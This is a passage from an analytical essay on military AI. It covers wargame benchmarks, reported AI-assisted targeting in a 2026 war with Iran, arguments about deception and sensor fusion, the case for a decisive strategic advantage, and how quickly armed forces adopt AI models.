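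On *WGSR-Bench*, a Chinese test built from wargame records, people scored 79.9 at reading a battlefield situation and the best model scored 58.2 (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The same caution applies to this result, because the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

A better test may come soon. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps competition scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, civilian officials and contractors will play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The AI uses game theory and adapts to its opponent, unlike the scripted enemy in the Mosaic games. Still, its makers can presumably rehearse in the simulation as often as they like, whereas in a real war the AI would have to learn the rules while people were dying.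 Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody should base military plans or doctrine on wargames that use language models without first making a case that this is safe, which outsiders can check.

### AI targeting against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, therefore probably goes too far in seeing the operations of early 2026 as a shift from human decisions towards autonomous chains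 of software.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies that there is any evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the reports are right, faster targeting did not make up for outdated intelligence and may have left people less time to notice the problem.

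The war is also poor evidence about wars between near-equals. Iran had far fewer resources than the United States, and Israel had already won control of the air over Iran in June 2025. A near-equal enemy would have shot at the aircraft, jammed their links and moved the targets. Even at one weapon per target, a thousand strikes a day would use up 30,000 weapons in a month, so a side that chooses targets faster needs larger stockpiles to benefit.

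### How a good enemy could absorb the advantage

Weisiger separates making better decisions from making faster ones. On better decisions, he argues that military opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. The Blotto tournaments suggest he overestimates how unpredictable people are. Human commanders also have to work through doctrine and staff routines, which make them easier to predict.

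Weisiger's argument about blind spots is stronger. AI that solves very hard problems can still make elementary mistakes, and an enemy has good reason to look for them. He also points out that an AI in Germany's position in 1940 might have identified the best available gamble, but it could still have failed.

Weisiger accepts that drone swarms might overwhelm defences faster than people could respond. But he expects simpler software to provide much of that speed, and an advanced rival would have such software too. He also thinks advanced AI would make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, so AI in both armies could make a stalemate more likely.

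In the RAND report, Burdette and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at what each side can know. They imagine software that runs deception continuously. As ScienceBlog describes it, the software would direct swarms of decoys, send fake radio messages and schedule troop movements for when no satellite was overhead. It would sometimes reveal real units if that added to the confusion.

Part of RAND's argument is that combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Suppose three sensors each report ten vehicles, and a computer has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them. If the enemy adds ten decoys, the number rises to about 6 followed by 36 zeros.

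The problem is less hopeless than it sounds from these numbers. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, and delivery companies manage well enough with approximate answers. A computer can also immediately rule out most matches because the reported positions are too far apart.

RAND also points out that no AI can analyse information it doesn't have, and this limit is harder to overcome. If an enemy has 10 missile launchers and 90 decoys that look identical to every available sensor, each object has a 10 percent chance of being real, however good the attacker's AI is. Fifty missiles, each hitting a different object, would destroy five launchers on average. To do better, the attacker needs a new sensor or a mistake by the enemy. But this helps the weaker side only if its decoys are that good, and the side with better AI would probably be better at both designing and spotting decoys.

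RAND also expects militaries to keep "mission command", in which senior commanders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. Units at the front and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, which is a good reason to doubt that one AI general could direct a whole war. This reason applies less to an army with a capable AI in every unit, because each copy could use its own unit's local information.

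### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Some writers expect advanced AI to provide much more than a better army. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead that would let one actor overpower all its rivals and shape the future alone. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a definition that is easier to check and requires much more than winning a war. An actor has such an advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so.

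In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates that a state would have more than a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The state might outgrow the rest of the world, invent "wonder weapons" or make nuclear retaliation impossible. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was under 10 percent, because nearly all the proposed weapons would leave the victim some way to hit back. Neither of them calculated their figure. The argument for a decisive advantage needs several premises, and some are much stronger than others.

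**An AI lead speeds up weapons research.** Pimpale expects the first superintelligent systems to develop weapons that people can already imagine and would otherwise build in the next 20 to 50 years. That lead would be at least as large as the American lead in precision weapons in 1991. The main objection is that research is partly physical. Engineers have to build prototypes, test them, and find out what breaks in the field. The United States needed ten years to remake Fogbank, a material it had made before. If a weapon takes two years to design, three to test and three to put into production, it would still take six years even if an AI designed it instantly. AI could also shorten the testing, through better simulation and fewer failed prototypes, but this is harder to predict.

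**An AI lead speeds up production.** If one of two equal economies grew by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the first would be twice as large after three years and four times as large after six. Under the square law, each doubling of output is worth as much as making each weapon four times as effective. But 30 percent is far faster than any large economy has grown, and factories need land, power, minerals and machine tools. The country with the best AI may also not have the most factories. China could have worse AI than the United States and still build more drones.

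**An AI lead could make cyberattacks far more damaging.** Weisiger thinks cyberattacks are where AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. But he argues that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to try, and that there is no reliable way into a system with no outside connection. RAND adds that AI could help defenders more than attackers by writing code with fewer flaws. Attackers might then target the AI tools that guard the network. RAND's argument seems to depend on both sides having good AI. A country with much weaker AI would keep its old, flawed software for longer and notice intruders more slowly. Even then, an attack that shuts down an enemy's networks for three days is decisive only if the attacker's army can achieve its objective in that time.

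**These gains multiply.** This is probably the strongest part of the case for a decisive win, because most past innovations improved one thing at a time. Suppose AI makes Arvia's forces twice as effective through better weapons and twice as effective again through better planning, and also doubles the replacements it can send. If the existing armies are equally strong, then under the square law with replacements, Arvia can match an enemy that sends four times as many replacements as Arvia did before AI. Better weapons alone would have offset a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. However, the gains may compete for the same resources. Computers that run weapons research can't direct drones at the same time, and a factory can't build the new drone while workers are refitting it.

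**The lead renews itself faster than rivals respond.** AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so better AI helps produce still better AI. In the version of the invented war that Arvia won by innovating, Arvia fielded an innovation every nine months and Boria took six months to counter each one, so Arvia was ahead two-thirds of the time. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, Arvia is still ahead two-thirds of the time. If it speeds up only Arvia, a new innovation arrives every four and a half months, before Boria has countered the last one, and Arvia is always ahead. Faster innovation therefore matters only if the rival can't speed up as well.

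Pimpale thinks that AI built the way it is today would take months to years to go from human level to far beyond it. Several projects could then improve together, perhaps without any getting very far ahead. A jump over hours or weeks would favour the leader much more. A proponent can fairly answer that a lead of a few months becomes more valuable as progress gets faster. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as good if performance doubles every year, and four times as good if it doubles every three months.

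Delaney worries that rivals wouldn't let a state gain a decisive advantage. The state couldn't credibly promise not to abuse its advantage, because afterwards nobody could hold it to the promise, so its rivals might prefer to attack first. Delaney says that *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes essentially this argument. Pimpale adds that the leading AI projects are quite vulnerable to sabotage and physical attack. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not what is running in them. A government might therefore overestimate a rival's progress and attack, or underestimate it and wait too long.

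Even a leader that met all of these conditions would have to prevent nuclear retaliation, which looks very hard against Russia or China.

### Three sizes of AI lead

Predictions about AI and war often disagree because they assume leads of different sizes.

The smallest lead a superior AI could give is better judgement with equal forces. The best evidence for what this could do comes from Hannibal, Napoleon and the German plan of 1940. Dupuy roughly estimates that the gap between the two generals at Antietam was worth about 63 percent more troops. A side with that edge should win most of its battles against an equal army. It could also win the war quickly if the enemy commits its reserves to the wrong place and has nowhere to retreat, as happened to France in 1940. A large country that avoids battle and rebuilds would be much harder to beat.

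AI would have one big advantage over the great commanders because it can be in many places at once. The Allied plan of 1813, to avoid Napoleon and attack his marshals, wouldn't work if every enemy corps had an equally good AI. Hannibal's colleagues in Spain would presumably also have done better with his judgement. But an enemy can steal a model or train its own, which could take less time than the many years Rome needed to produce Scipio.

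If the leading side also produces weapons faster, it would have something like Germany's loss ratio on the Eastern Front combined with the Soviet Union's ability to replace losses. It would win under either of Lanchester's laws, and Weisiger's point about constant resupply would work in its favour. But it would be winning by attrition, which can take years. The Soviet Union was far outbuilding Germany in tanks by 1942, and the war still lasted until 1945. In that time, a near-equal enemy could do a lot of damage, or could threaten to use nuclear weapons as its army began to give way.

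The largest lead that superior AI could give is a lead in all technology at once. The closest modern parallel is the Gulf War, but the reruns of 73 Easting are a reason for caution, because the American lead mattered far less when the simulated Iraqis avoided their two big mistakes. Nobody has rerun the battle with weapons from 40 years later, though, and good sentries and deep holes might not have saved the defenders from such weapons. An enemy that far behind would no longer be a near-equal when the fighting started, even if it had been one when the AI race began. The important contest would have been the peacetime race, and the American nuclear monopoly suggests that winning such a race doesn't automatically bring political control.

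### AI leads and military adoption in late 2026

Current leads are much smaller than that. The strongest public models in December 2026 are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider than the public one.

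China is catching up in AI partly by copying. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. One American official regards it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. A rival can evidently learn a good deal from an AI model by asking it questions, but nobody can copy a stealth aircraft that way. On advanced technology more broadly, RAND's *Recapturing Technology Leadership* (2026) says China has taken the lead in many areas and is catching up in others.

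Armed forces start using AI models long after laboratories develop them. In July 2025, the War College team was using GPT-4o on a classified network, 14 months after OpenAI released it and after OpenAI had released stronger models. That delay is longer than the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which is some months. None of the six companies' tools in DASH-3 was ready for real use, and certifying new software for the Air Force's classified networks can take months.

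Governments are trying to speed up military adoption of AI. The Pentagon issued an AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026. The National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that drafts of the 2026 defence law included requirements for the Pentagon to integrate commercial AI and set up teams to manage the models. M. L. R. Smith reports in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August 2026, and that about 550 people had used it in exercises at one of the alliance's training centres. Smith expects sophisticated analysis to become available to far more people and organisations, which would make it a less distinctive advantage.

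China's military also treats AI as central to its plans, and RAND (2026) links this to China's goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. Owen Daniels examined both countries' programmes in *The "AI RMA"* and thinks that in the near term AI is more likely to complete the older revolution in sensors and precision weapons than to start a new one.

RAND's authors suspect that the advantage may go to whichever side adapts its organisation best, even if its algorithms are worse. A simple sum shows why:

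lead in the field = lead in the laboratory + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

If Arvia's laboratories are six months ahead of Boria's, but its military takes 24 months to field a new model and Boria's takes 18, both armies get equally good AI at the same time. If Arvia cut its delay to 12 months, its army would be a year ahead without any improvement in its laboratories.
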